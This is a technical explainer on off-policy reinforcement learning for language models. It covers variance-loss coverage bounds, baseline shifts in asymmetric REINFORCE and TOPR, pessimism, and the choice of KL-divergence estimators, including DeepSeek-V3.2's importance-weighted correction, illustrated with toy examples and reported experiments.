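*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) also credits the summed form with avoiding the double-sampling problem, but the problem disappears because transitions in text generation are deterministic. When transitions are random, squaring a residual adds the variance of the next state's value to the loss, and removing that variance takes two independent samples of the next state. The token-by-token residual also avoids the problem in text, and the summed form would have it if tool replies were random.

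Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 competition problems and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. With four responses per prompt, their method averaged 45.4%, compared with 44.1% for GRPO. With one response, it averaged 42.9%, compared with 41.9% for PPO, and used a third less GPU memory than PPO because it needs no value network. The gains are small, but the method is simpler. The current model generated new responses for every training step, so these results are not evidence about how the method performs on old data.

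### How much data the variance loss needs

So far, the argument has assumed exact averages under µ. A real dataset has n prompts with a group of at least two responses to each. Let π̂ be the policy with the lowest variance loss on this dataset, chosen from a finite set Π that contains π*. Cao and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ζ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ c (H + B) √((1 + C) log(|Π|/ζ) / n).

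The left-hand side is the regret of π̂. The symbols on the right are:

- c, a numerical constant (the proof gives about 4.6);
- H, the number of tokens in a response, with a reward between 0 and 1 for each token;
- B, the largest size of β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over all responses and all policies in Π;
- |Π|, the number of candidate policies;
- ζ, the probability that the bound fails;
- C, the coverage coefficient, which measures how far the data are from what the candidate policies would write.

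To define C, let d_t^π(y) be the probability that π begins its response with the first t tokens of y. The χ² divergence at position t is E_µ[(d_t^π/d_t^µ)²] − 1. C is the sum of these divergences over all positions, maximised over the policies in Π. A finite C therefore requires the data to cover every policy in Π, including bad ones, a condition called all-policy coverage.

The proof has three steps. First, the regret equals β KL(π̂, π*), averaged over prompts. Second, that divergence is at most a multiple of the square root of the variance loss under µ. The multiple depends on C because the loss measures errors on µ's responses, while the regret depends on π̂'s responses. Third, π* has zero loss on any dataset, so the policy with the lowest loss on the dataset has a true loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Because of the square root in the second step, the regret shrinks as 1/√n, so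 halving the bound takes four times as many prompts. The number of responses per prompt doesn't appear in the bound.

Yuan and colleagues say that a similar bound avoids the exponential variance of sequence weights, because it compares the distributions of states at each position instead of whole sequences. This helps in a game where many orders of moves lead to the same position. In text, however, the state is the entire prefix, so at the last token the χ² divergence is exactly E_µ[w²] − 1, the variance of the sequence weights. For a candidate policy with the token ratios from the earlier example, whose second moment is 1.01, the divergence is about 21,000 at token 1,000 and the sum over all positions is about 2.1 million. The variance loss avoids noisy weights during training, but its guarantee still has the same exponential factor. This guarantee is only an upper bound, so training may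 need far less data.

### A response that is missing from the data

The three-response problem shows why all-policy coverage matters, even though nobody wants to learn the bad policies in Π. Let µ = (0.5, 0.495, 0.005), so that the worst response is very rare. Data from µ cover π* well, since the second moment of its importance weights is only about 1.4. For the policy that always gives the worst response, the second moment is 200.

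A sample of 100 responses has a 61% chance of not containing the worst response at all. As in the CoPG example without the best response, the loss then fixes only the ratio between the other two, and every policy of the form

(0.731(1 − q), 0.269(1 − q), q)

has a loss of zero. At q = 0.035 this is π*, with no regret. At q = 0.9 the model gives the worst response nine times out of ten, and its regret is 1.35. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two.

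Cao and colleagues tested this on a tree with six binary choices, giving 64 possible responses. At each step, the preferred choice earns +1 and the other −1, and the reference policy chooses at random. The behaviour policy makes the wrong choice with probability ε. They minimised the variance loss on 128 groups of eight responses with β = 0.8, and measured the regret exactly. Their coverage factor is one plus the largest χ² divergence at the last step.

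| ε | All-policy coverage factor | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 × 10³ | 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 × 10⁴ | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 10⁶ | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 10¹² | 1.33 |

The regret rises as the behaviour policy makes fewer mistakes. At ε = 0.01, copying the data distribution would give a regret of 0.23, but minimising the variance loss gives 1.33, because the data contain almost no evidence about wrong choices. The reference policy's regret is 3.05.

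In a harder version, with ε = 0.001 and β = 0.4, the regret was about 1.5 with either 100 groups or a million, so more data did not help. In every run the researchers inspected, both the learned policy and π* had practically zero loss, so better optimisation could not have helped either. A small shift in the baseline removes most of this regret, as the next section explains.

### Coverage for preference methods

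DPO and IPO have the same weakness. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that these methods need global coverage, meaning that a single constant, the coverage constant, bounds π(y)/π_ref(y) for every policy and every response. They assume that the reference model also supplied the data. Their counterexample has three responses, one of which the reference model never produces. A policy can fit the rewards of the other two almost perfectly and still give the third some probability, which makes its KL penalty infinite. With global coverage, DPO's regret is at most proportional to the coverage constant times the square root of its error on the data.

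Online RLHF needs less data coverage, even if its reward model is trained on the same fixed dataset. It calculates the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so it penalises drift towards unfamiliar text as soon as the policy starts producing such text. If the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, the final policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R′/β, and the data only need to cover policies within that bound. This can still require broad coverage, because a policy with a modest KL divergence may make particular responses far more likely than the reference does.

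On a fixed dataset, CoPG and AGRO share DPO's limitation because they apply the penalty only to responses in the data. To address this, Song and colleagues train with DPO on the fixed pairs and add a KL penalty calculated on fresh responses, which don't need scores. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, this cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%.

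These results treat each response as separate, whereas a language model generalises from one response to another. Song and colleagues also analyse policies whose logits are linear in features, for which the data must cover the directions in feature space but not every response. They construct a case in which DPO makes every response in the dataset less likely, or at least no more likely, and correctly moves the probability to a better response outside it. Global coverage of individual responses is therefore too strict a standard for real models, but nobody knows how to measure the relevant kind of coverage for a large network.

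Changing the loss function cannot entirely remove the dependence on coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of every method that learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, and the bound depends on how well the source of the responses covers the optimal policy.

However, a better method can work with coverage of π* alone. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes this single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient when each response is a single choice. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) shows that it also suffices when the penalty uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction. In the example with the rare third response, requiring coverage of π* alone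 lowers the relevant factor from 200 to 1.4.

Samples from the reference model always provide some coverage of π*. If rewards are between 0 and 1, π* makes no response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as π_ref does. That is a factor of 7.4 for β = 0.5 and 22,000 for β = 0.1. At the β of 0.002 that Yuan and colleagues used, the limit is e⁵⁰⁰, which is too large to be of practical use. Right-or-wrong rewards also give a limit of 1/p, where p is the reference model's success rate, so the factor is at most 5 at any β for a problem the model solves one time in five. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, points out that the exponential limit relies on deterministic transitions and gives a weaker guarantee for random ones.

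A method usually needs pessimism to benefit from single-policy coverage, meaning that it must rate poorly covered responses below their estimated value. Liu constructs problems in which a method that uses its estimates uncorrected has a large regret even though the data cover π* well, because many of the possible choices are rare. A pessimistic version avoids this failure by subtracting a penalty that grows as the number of samples shrinks. Counting samples of each response is impossible for a language model, so pessimism has to take another form, such as a deliberately lowered baseline.

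## Asymmetric REINFORCE: shifting the baseline on purpose

Arnal and colleagues at Meta released asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE) in June 2025, and presented it at NeurIPS later that year. AsymRE takes the responses from µ as they are, with no importance weights, clipping or KL penalty, and moves the parameters along

E_µ[(r(y) − V) ∇log π(y)],

where the trainer chooses the baseline V. If correct answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, V = 0 amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers, and V = 1 only makes the wrong answers less likely. Lowering V strengthens the push towards good responses and weakens the push away from bad ones. Arnal and colleagues favour a low V for old samples because a model has less to learn from another model's failures, which it might never have produced itself.

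### Crossing the average reward

Let r̄ be the mean reward under µ. With one logit per response, the expected step on the logit of response i is

µ_i (r_i − V) − π_i (r̄ − V).

The first term stays constant during training. If V is below r̄, the second term lowers each response's logit in proportion to its current probability, and the policy converges. If V equals r̄, the second term is zero, so every logit changes at a constant rate and the probability of the response with the largest µ_i(r_i − V) approaches 1. If V is above r̄, the second term raises the logits of likely responses most, so early differences in probability grow and the final policy depends on the starting policy.

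For V below r̄, Arnal and colleagues prove that the policy converges to

π_i = max(µ_i (r_i − V) − τ, 0) / (r̄ − V),

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response problem with µ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), r̄ is 1.35, and the limits are as follows.

| V | Limit policy | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.19, 0.30, 0.52) | 1.57 |
| 1.0 | (0.43, 0.57, 0) | 2.21 |
| 1.3 | (0.30, 0.70, 0) | 2.15 |
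| 1.35 | (0, 1, 0) | 2.00 |

Every limit is better than µ, as the theorem guarantees for V below r̄. None is optimal, because without a KL penalty the best policy always gives the first response. Raising V helps at first because it removes the worst response, but then it starts to remove the best one, which is rare in the data. With right-or-wrong rewards, the same subtraction of τ removes rare correct answers and keeps common ones.

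A trainer can repeat the process, using each limit policy as the next µ. With V fixed, the mean reward never falls from one round to the next, and it reaches the maximum only if V is below a threshold that depends on the first µ. In the toy problem the threshold is 1.33, and with a higher V the first round permanently eliminates the best response. A very low V avoids this but makes learning slow.

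Arnal and colleagues illustrate this with 100 possible responses with random rewards between 0 and 1. The mean reward under µ is about 0.54. In a single round, no value of V achieves a reward above about 0.89, although the best response has a reward of 0.999. When V reaches 0.54, the limit policy abruptly goes from covering many responses to only one. Over 40 rounds of 500 steps, baselines of 0.5 or less end with higher rewards than baselines of 0.525 and 0.54, and training with any baseline at or above the mean stops improving after the first round.

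### Tests on language models

Each prompt has its own mean reward, so for language models AsymRE uses the group mean minus a fixed shift δ as the baseline. Arnal and colleagues write the shift as a negative number added to the mean. They gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, and sampled eight answers per prompt. If two are correct, the mean is −0.5 and the advantages are +1.5 and −0.5. A shift of 0.1 changes them to +1.6 and −0.4. If all eight are wrong, each gets an advantage of +0.1, so the update makes them slightly more likely, whereas GRPO's reward term would contribute nothing to the update.

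The experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B on MATH and on a larger set of competition problems. The sampling model was a copy of the model being trained, refreshed only every 250 steps. On MATH, Arnal and colleagues tried baselines from 0.5 below the group mean to 0.3 above it. Training accuracy improved as the baseline rose towards the mean, and test accuracy improved less. When the baseline was at or above the mean, both collapsed, and they collapsed sooner with higher baselines. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are, also fell faster with a higher baseline.

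On Llama 8B, all seven runs with no shift collapsed, while a shift of 0.1 made training more stable. The collapse came late, at the very end of the run in the main experiment, so a shorter test would have favoured the unshifted mean. The theory predicts the loss of variety but does not fully explain the drop in accuracy, because in the tabular problem a policy that always gives one response can still have a good reward. Arnal and colleagues suggest that a language model needs variety to handle many different prompts.

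The theorem about repeated rounds also does not apply exactly, because it assumes a fixed V, whereas the group mean rises as the model improves. For the tabular policy, each round that runs to its limit still improves on the last, but a later round can now eliminate the best response.

AsymRE learned faster than GRPO and ended with higher accuracy in this setting, although Arnal and colleagues call for more testing. In an outside comparison, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* reports an average accuracy of 48.4% for AsymRE and 46.4% for GRPO over seven mathematics tests. Results on individual tests were mixed, with AsymRE 9 points ahead on MATH500 but behind on AMC23 and both AIME tests.

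### The shift as added imitation

AsymRE as published has no KL penalty. Cao and colleagues add one by replacing r with the regularised reward R_π and lowering its mean m by δ:

E_µ[(R_π − (m − δ)) ∇log π] = E_µ[(R_π − m) ∇log π] + δ E_µ[∇log π].

The first term on the right is AGRO's update, which descends the variance loss. The second is the imitation step from the first section: δ times the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on µ's samples. The whole update therefore climbs

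−Var_µ(R_π)/(2β) + δ E_µ[log π].

At π*, the first term of the update is zero and only the imitation term remains. With one logit per response, the update is then δ(µ − π*), which pulls the policy towards the data. The shifted baseline therefore does not preserve the optimum, whereas the group mean does.

To find where the update stops instead, set the expected step on each logit to zero:

µ_i (R_i − m) + δ(µ_i − π_i) = 0, or R_i = m − δ + δ π_i/µ_i.

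A response that π favours more than µ does must now have an above-average regularised reward. This is also the condition for maximising

J(π) − (δ/2) χ²(π, µ),

where χ²(π, µ) is the variance of the importance weights, as before. The shifted update never calculates these weights, but it ends at the policy that would be best if the objective charged for their variance. The table shows the cost in the toy problem, with exact averages, β = 0.5 and µ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7).

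| δ | Stopping point | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.705, 0.260, 0.035) | 0 |
| 0.01 | (0.682, 0.279, 0.039) | 0.0007 |
| 0.1 | (0.535, 0.389, 0.076) | 0.034 |
| 1 | (0.238, 0.341, 0.421) | 0.44 |

### Why the bias can help with limited data

With unlimited data, every positive δ makes the result worse. A positive δ helps when the data don't determine a single policy. In the previous section's example, the worst response was missing from the sample, and every policy of the form (0.731(1 − q), 0.269(1 − q), q) had a variance loss of zero. Among these policies, the imitation term favours q = 0, because the average log-likelihood of the data is a constant plus log(1 − q). A tiny positive δ therefore selects a policy close to (0.731, 0.269, 0), with a regret of about 0.018, compared with 1.35 at q = 0.9.

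This is why a small shift removes most of the regret in Cao and colleagues' tree experiment. In the hardest version, the variance loss alone left a regret of about 1.5 because the data contained almost no wrong choices. Copying the data distribution would have given a regret of about 0.01.

The same preference does harm when the missing response is a good one. In the earlier example where the data never contain the best response, the unshifted update leaves that response with a probability of 0.24, and the regret is 0.23. A tiny shift eventually drives that probability to zero and raises the regret to 0.61. Lowering the baseline amounts to assuming that unsampled responses are worse than sampled ones. This is usually reasonable for a competent µ, since most possible texts are bad answers, but lowering the baseline also limits how far the policy can improve on its data.

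### Pessimism as a game

Treating unsampled responses as likely to be poor is a form of pessimism. Cao and colleagues make this precise by rewriting the shifted update as a game against an opponent who chooses the rewards.

Every policy π is optimal for the reward function s(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing a reward model s. The variance loss is the variance of r − s under µ, which measures how badly that model fits the observed rewards.

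Now let a player pick a policy p to maximise its gain over µ if s were the true reward, counting the KL penalty for both. The player's best choice is π itself, whose regularised reward under s is zero for every response. What remains is −E_µ[s] plus a constant, which is β times the supervised fine-tuning loss. Minimising

β × (fine-tuning loss) + η × (variance loss)

is therefore the same as choosing the reward model that minimises the player's best gain plus η times the misfit. Here η sets how strictly the model must fit the data, and "variance loss" means the variance without AGRO's factor of ½. For groups of K responses, this is the shifted update with δ = (K − 1)/(2Kη).

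In this version of the game, the opponent moves first and the player responds. A minimax theorem lets us reverse the order, so the learned policy is the one with the highest gain under the worst reward model that still roughly fits the data. If the data contain little information about a response, the opponent can assign it a low reward and still fit the data almost as well, so the player avoids it.

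With exact averages and no restriction on the reward models, the opponent's best reply is to understate each reward by (π/µ)/(2η), up to a constant. This lowers the player's gain by χ²(π, µ)/(2η) but increases the misfit term by χ²(π, µ)/(4η), so the player's net loss is χ²(π, µ)/(4η). For large groups, where δ = 1/(2η), this equals the earlier penalty of (δ/2)χ²(π, µ).

For a dataset of n prompts, Cao and colleagues set η = √n and prove that, with probability at least 1 − ζ, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

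J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ c (Σ_t χ²_t(π, µ) + (H + B)² log(N/ζ)) / √n

for any comparison policy π that π_ref supports and whose KL penalty is at most B. The symbols are those of the bound for the variance loss, except that N counts the policies needed to approximate the whole class. The subscript t means the divergence between the distributions over the first t tokens.

The bound no longer requires the data to cover bad policies in the class, because it involves only the coverage of the comparison policy. We can also choose a comparison policy that the data cover well. For example, if µ answers correctly 20% of the time, the policy that gives µ's correct answers in the same proportions has importance weights of 5 or 0. Its divergence is 4 for whole responses and at most 4 at every earlier position, so it does not grow without limit as responses get longer. The bound is still far too loose to give useful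 numerical predictions for long responses, because of the factor (H + B)². Its guarantee for π̂ relative to π* is also only as good as the data's coverage of π*.

With η = √n, the shift is (K − 1)/(2K√n). For eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts, that is about 0.004, and it halves when the number of prompts quadruples. As the data grow, the stopping point approaches π*. Arnal and colleagues recommend 0.1, which corresponds to 0.05 when rewards run from 0 to 1 and is more than ten times as large. However, the two values serve different purposes, since Arnal and colleagues' runs had no KL penalty and kept refreshing the data.

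### The closure assumption

Reversing the order of moves requires the set of reward models to be convex, up to constants. In terms of policies, whenever π₁ and π₂ are in the class, the class must also contain the policy proportional to

π₁(y)^α π₂(y)^(1−α)

for every α between 0 and 1. Mixing the logarithms of two policies this way corresponds to averaging their reward models.

A table with a separate probability for every response satisfies this condition, as does a softmax over whole responses whose logits are linear in the parameters. A language model generally does not, even if its next-token logits are linear. The formula multiplies the probabilities of whole responses, so the mixture's next-token probabilities depend on how closely the two policies' probabilities match across all possible continuations. The network would have to capture this dependence for every pair of policies it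 can represent. A large model may do so approximately, but it is not guaranteed to.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimiser and that the class contains π*. The missing-response example and the decomposition into variance and imitation don't depend on any of these assumptions, so the case for a small shift is stronger than the case for this bound.

### Pessimism without an explicit shift

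Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, use the same idea to explain why methods without importance weights work on stale samples. They study regressions that fit β log(π/µ) to an advantage A, with the behaviour policy also serving as the reference. If ρ = π/µ, the policy stops where

log ρ(y) + τ ρ(y) = A(y)/β,

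with τ again set so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for ρ involves the Lambert W function, so they call the result a Lambert policy. With τ = 0, ρ is exp(A/β), the familiar exponential form. With τ above zero, ρ grows much more slowly for high advantages, roughly in proportion to A instead of exponentially. With τ below zero, it grows faster than the exponential, and small errors in A can have very large effects.

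Averaging the equation over µ gives

τ = E_µ[A]/β + KL(µ, π),

so the centring of the advantage decides the regime. Sakhi and colleagues choose A = r − r̄ + β, which lowers the mean reward by β and ensures that τ is at least 1. In the notation of the shifted update, their method has δ = βτ, so the two explanations describe the same χ² penalty. They differ in its size. Cao and colleagues let it vanish as data accumulate, whereas Sakhi and colleagues keep it at β or more and treat the more conservative policy as the target.

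Their experiments compare this choice with OAPL, a regression method whose baseline is an estimate of the soft value from the rewards in the group. This baseline is poor when the group has few samples. With one correct answer in four and β = 0.1, the estimate is 0.86, so the reward minus the baseline is +0.14 for the correct answer and −0.86 for each wrong one. The shifted mean is 0.15, which gives +0.85 and −0.15. Sakhi and colleagues prove that the finite-group estimate makes τ negative on average, whereas the exact soft value would give τ = 0.

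They trained Qwen3-8B with groups of four on mathematics problems. With samples 32 steps old, their method remained stable at β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL lost entropy and accuracy at small β. At lags of up to 256 steps, their method reached higher accuracy than OAPL, whose entropy either collapsed or grew erratically.

These tests support a baseline near the group mean, but they provide little evidence about the extra shift. At β = 0.001 the shift is 0.001, which is negligible compared with the gap between the mean and OAPL's baseline, and no run used the plain mean. The OAPL runs also used a single β, whereas in practice OAPL computes its baseline with a much larger β, which brings the baseline close to the mean.

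### TOPR: limit the push against bad responses

Le Roux and colleagues attribute the risk of instability to the negative examples. An unweighted update keeps lowering log π for a bad response with the same weight however unlikely the response has become, and log π has no lower limit. They argue that a baseline can guarantee stability only if it is as low as the worst reward, and then the model no longer learns from negative examples what to avoid.

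Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) gives responses with positive rewards a weight of 1 and responses with negative rewards a weight of min(π/µ, 1). As a bad response becomes rare under π, its weight falls towards zero, so the updates gradually stop lowering its probability. A good response keeps its full weight even when π has made it unlikely, so the policy can learn to produce it again. TOPR needs no KL penalty, but it does need µ(y).

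With rewards of ±1 and one logit per response, TOPR and supervised fine-tuning on µ's correct answers converge to the same policy, which gives only those answers, in the same relative proportions as µ. Any advantage from the negative examples must therefore come from faster learning or from how a network generalises between responses.

Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for one pass over a fixed set of its own solutions to GSM8K problems, 16 per problem. Training with TOPR gave clearly higher accuracy than training on the correct solutions alone. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first, then collapsed into mostly invalid output. PPO stalled because its clip removed most of the data, and DPO did better than PPO but stayed well below TOPR. Exact importance weights matched TOPR under ordinary gradient clipping. With much looser clipping and 60% negative examples, exact weights made the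 model worse, while TOPR still improved it.

TOPR and AsymRE disagree about which way to move the baseline. Le Roux and colleagues vary the baseline c and track the effective share of positive examples,

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)),

where p is the actual share. Accuracy was highest at an effective share of 10–20% on both GSM8K and MATH, and on GSM8K it fell markedly above 50%. Using the mean reward as the baseline always gives exactly 50%, and AsymRE's lower baseline gives more. In a dataset with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, an effective share of 15% requires c = 0.7, far above the mean of 0. AsymRE collapsed at baselines much closer to the mean than that.

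The weights can explain the difference. Without them, a high baseline drives π away from the data with nothing to stop it, so AsymRE has to forgo some of what π could learn from failures. TOPR's weights already limit that push, so it can put more emphasis on failures. This counts against the idea that π can learn little from another model's failures, at least when that model is the starting checkpoint, as it was in these experiments. The results fit better with the pessimistic reading, in which the problem is that π moves into regions the data do not cover. Varying the weights and the baseline together on the same stale data would test this directly, but no experiment has done so yet.

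## Estimating the KL penalty from old samples: DeepSeek-V3.2

Contrastive Policy Gradient and AGRO include the KL penalty in the reward, so the baseline applies to it too. GRPO instead subtracts a separate penalty in the loss and estimates it from the sampled tokens. This estimate is biased if the tokens came from an older checkpoint, and the penalty's gradient is wrong even for tokens sampled from the current model. In December 2025, DeepSeek changed this term to train its language model DeepSeek-V3.2.

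### Three estimates of one divergence

For a response sampled from π, let h = log(π/π_ref) and u = π_ref/π, so that h = −log u. The usual estimates of KL(π, π_ref) from that response are

k1 = h, k2 = h²/2, k3 = u − 1 + h.

k1 applies the definition of the divergence to one sample. It is unbiased but noisy, and can be negative. In a blog post, Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explained why k2 is a good estimate despite its bias, and how to remove the bias while keeping the variance low. The result is k3. Since u averages one under π, adding u − 1 leaves the average unchanged, and k3 is never negative because log u is at most u − 1.

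Suppose the ratio π/π_ref for each token typically differs from one by about 10%. The KL divergence is then about 0.005 per token. The standard deviation of a single k1 estimate is about 0.1, twenty times the divergence, while that of a single k3 estimate is about 0.007.

When the policy is further from the reference, k3 can have a higher variance than k1. At π* in the three-response problem, the divergence is 0.385. k2 averages 0.295, so its bias is large. k1 and k3 both average 0.385, but k3 has a variance of 1.25 and k1 only 0.44, because k3 is 6.2 for the rare third response. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that k3 is not guaranteed to have a lower variance than k1, and they found cases where k3's variance was unbounded.

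### From the value to the gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence more than its value. By the product rule, any estimate k satisfies

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k ∇log π].

The first term describes how the estimate changes for a given response, and the second how the policy changes which responses it samples. Automatic differentiation of a batch average gives only the first term, because by then the responses are fixed. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what this does to each estimate:

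- ∇k1 = ∇log π, which averages zero. Differentiating k1 imposes no penalty and only adds noise.
- ∇k2 = h ∇log π, which averages exactly ∇KL(π, π_ref), although k2 itself is biased.
- ∇k3 = (1 − u) ∇log π. Since πu = π_ref, its average is −E_π_ref[∇log π], which is ∇KL(π_ref, π), the gradient of the divergence with its arguments reversed.

Tang and Munos call k3's regularising effect incidental because it comes entirely from the added u − 1 term, which is optional when estimating the KL value. Doubling that term leaves the value estimate unbiased but doubles the penalty's gradient, and omitting it removes the penalty. Liu (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, also chooses an estimator by its gradient.

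### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

A trainer can also treat the estimate as a constant and subtract β times it from the reward. The policy gradient then multiplies the estimate by the score, which gives the second term of the product rule instead of the first. For k1, the second term is the whole gradient, so putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. The result is the regularised reward from the earlier sections. PPO for RLHF traditionally works this way, whereas GRPO puts k3 in the loss.

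With k3 in the reward, the expected penalty gradient is ∇KL(π, π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref, π). Near the reference the two terms almost cancel, so the penalty does little to keep the policy there. Further away, the penalty can push the policy even further from the reference. A response that is much less likely under π than under π_ref has a large k3, which lowers its reward and makes it less likely still. k1 is negative for such a response, so using k1 as the penalty raises the reward and makes the response more likely again.

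In the three-response problem with fresh samples, exact averages and β = 0.5, the placements end at these policies.

| Penalty | Stopping point | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | (0.705, 0.260, 0.035) | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | (0.681, 0.224, 0.096) | 0.019 |
| k1 in the loss | (1, 0, 0) | 0.17 |
| k3 in the reward | (1, 0, 0) | 0.17 |

GRPO's use of k3 in the loss is the mildest of the three errors here. The reversed divergence heavily penalises making any response that the reference policy produces rare, so the worst response still has almost three times its optimal probability.

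Using the same unbiased estimate in both the reward and the loss gives both terms of the product rule, so the gradient is correct for both k1 and k3. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training Qwen2.5-7B on MATH problems with fresh samples. All three correct configurations (k1 in the reward, k1 in both places and k3 in both places) scored higher than k3 in the loss alone.

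### DeepSeek's correction

On old samples, the average of k3 is not a KL divergence. The documentation for PyTorch's k3 function, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, states that on tokens from another source the result is still non-negative but estimates neither KL divergence. Published GRPO nevertheless averages k3 over µ's tokens without a weight. With µ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), an exact reward gradient and this penalty, the three-response policy stops at about (0.63, 0.18, 0.19), with a regret of 0.089. The penalty does most to keep up the third response's probability because µ samples that response most often.

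Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identified the missing weight in May 2025 and proposed multiplying k3 by the token's importance weight. DeepSeek (2025) adopted the same formula for DeepSeek-V3.2. The penalty for token t becomes

ρ_t k3_t,

where ρ_t is the token ratio π/µ, and h, u and k3 now refer to the probabilities of a single token given its prefix.

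To see what the weight does, fix a prefix and average over the next token a. The µ in the denominator cancels:

E_µ[ρ k3] = Σ µ(a) (π(a)/µ(a)) k3(a) = E_π[k3] = KL(π, π_ref) at that prefix.

Since µ does not depend on the parameters, differentiating the samples now gives the full gradient. The gradient for one token is

∇(ρ k3) = ρ k3 ∇log π + ρ (1 − u) ∇log π = ρ h ∇log π.

The u cancels, so the correction weights the gradient of k2 by ρ. It also changes the update on fresh samples, where ρ equals one but its gradient is not zero. That gradient supplies the term that differentiating k3 alone leaves out, so an implementation must differentiate through ρ. If ρ is treated as a constant, the weight still corrects for sampling from the old policy, but the gradient is that of the reversed divergence.

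DeepSeek's main argument for the change is stability. Suppose a token has probability 0.1 under π_ref, 0.01 under µ and 0.0001 under π. The original penalty multiplies the token's score by 1 − u = −999, so one such token can dominate a batch. The corrected factor is ρh = 0.01 × (−6.9), or about −0.07. Whenever π is below π_ref, the corrected factor never exceeds π_ref/(eµ) in magnitude, whereas the original is unbounded. The noise can return when π is far above µ, because ρ is then large and GRPO's clip applies only to the reward term.

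The reward term needs a matching correction. In the AGRO section's example, combining an exact KL gradient with an unweighted reward term eliminated the third response. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps GRPO's clipped token ratios on the reward term and masks some stale responses, as the next section describes. It also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the effective KL coefficient no longer varies between prompts.

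DeepSeek supports the correction with this argument about gradients and reports no experiment that isolates its effect. It also found that training on mathematics can benefit from a weak KL penalty or none, in which case the correction has little or no effect. Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 6 percentage points over DAPO on the AIME tests, but their method also changes the clipping and periodically updates the reference policy.

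A trainer can obtain the same average without a ratio by using the method of Amini and colleagues, who replace the sampled estimate at each prefix with the exact KL divergence, summed over every possible next token. They prove that for fresh samples this is unbiased and never has a higher variance than k1. It has another advantage on old samples, which they do not discuss. The sum uses π's probabilities for the next token, so it does not depend on which token was sampled from µ, although the prefixes still come from µ.

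### What a token-level penalty omits

DeepSeek describes the corrected gradient as unbiased. This is true of the KL divergence for the next token, averaged over prefixes that µ wrote. The objective J instead contains the divergence between distributions over whole responses,

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ_t E_π[D_t(y_<t)],

where D_t is the next-token divergence after the prefix y_<t. Its gradient is

Σ_t E_π[∇D_t(y_<t)] + Σ_t E_π[D_t(y_<t) ∇log π(y_<t)].

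The corrected penalty estimates the first sum, but with prefixes from µ instead of π. It omits the second sum, which accounts for how early tokens determine what comes later.

Suppose the first token of a response chooses between methods A and B, and both π and π_ref pick each one half the time. The rest of the response has a KL divergence of 2 from the reference after A and 0 after B. The full KL gradient on the logit of A is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, so the penalty should discourage A. But the token-level penalty has zero gradient at the first token, because π and π_ref agree there. It therefore can't make the policy choose A less often, although it can make the continuation after A more like the reference.

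Tang and Munos show that this happens even when µ = π. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that importance weights correct for which policy generated the tokens but do not supply the missing term. This is true of token weights and of any weights that the trainer treats as constants. Weighting k3_t by the product of all ratios up to t, and differentiating through that product, would give the full gradient, but for long responses the product has the exponential variance described earlier.

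DeepSeek's update is therefore biased for J, and it generally doesn't keep the policy at the optimum π*. At π*, the reward gradient and the full KL gradient cancel, so omitting part of the KL gradient leaves a non-zero step.

### A squared penalty needs a baseline too

The correction also requires µ(y), which is unknown for many fixed datasets. Tang and Munos point to the average of h² under µ as an off-policy alternative that needs no ratio. They call it the only regularisation that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but whether it does so depends on the baseline.

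Take the penalty (β/2) E_µ[h²], where h is again the log-ratio of the whole response. Its gradient is β E_µ[h ∇log π]. Suppose that the reward part subtracts the group mean of the rewards, which for large groups is r̄, the mean reward under µ. The full update is then

E_µ[(r − r̄) ∇log π] − β E_µ[h ∇log π] = E_µ[(R_π − r̄) ∇log π].

At π* every regularised reward equals the soft value V*, which leaves

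(V* − r̄) E_µ[∇log π*].

This is generally not zero. In the three-response problem with µ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), it is about (−0.47, −0.05, +0.52). This pulls the policy back towards the data, to the wrong stopping point found in the AGRO section.

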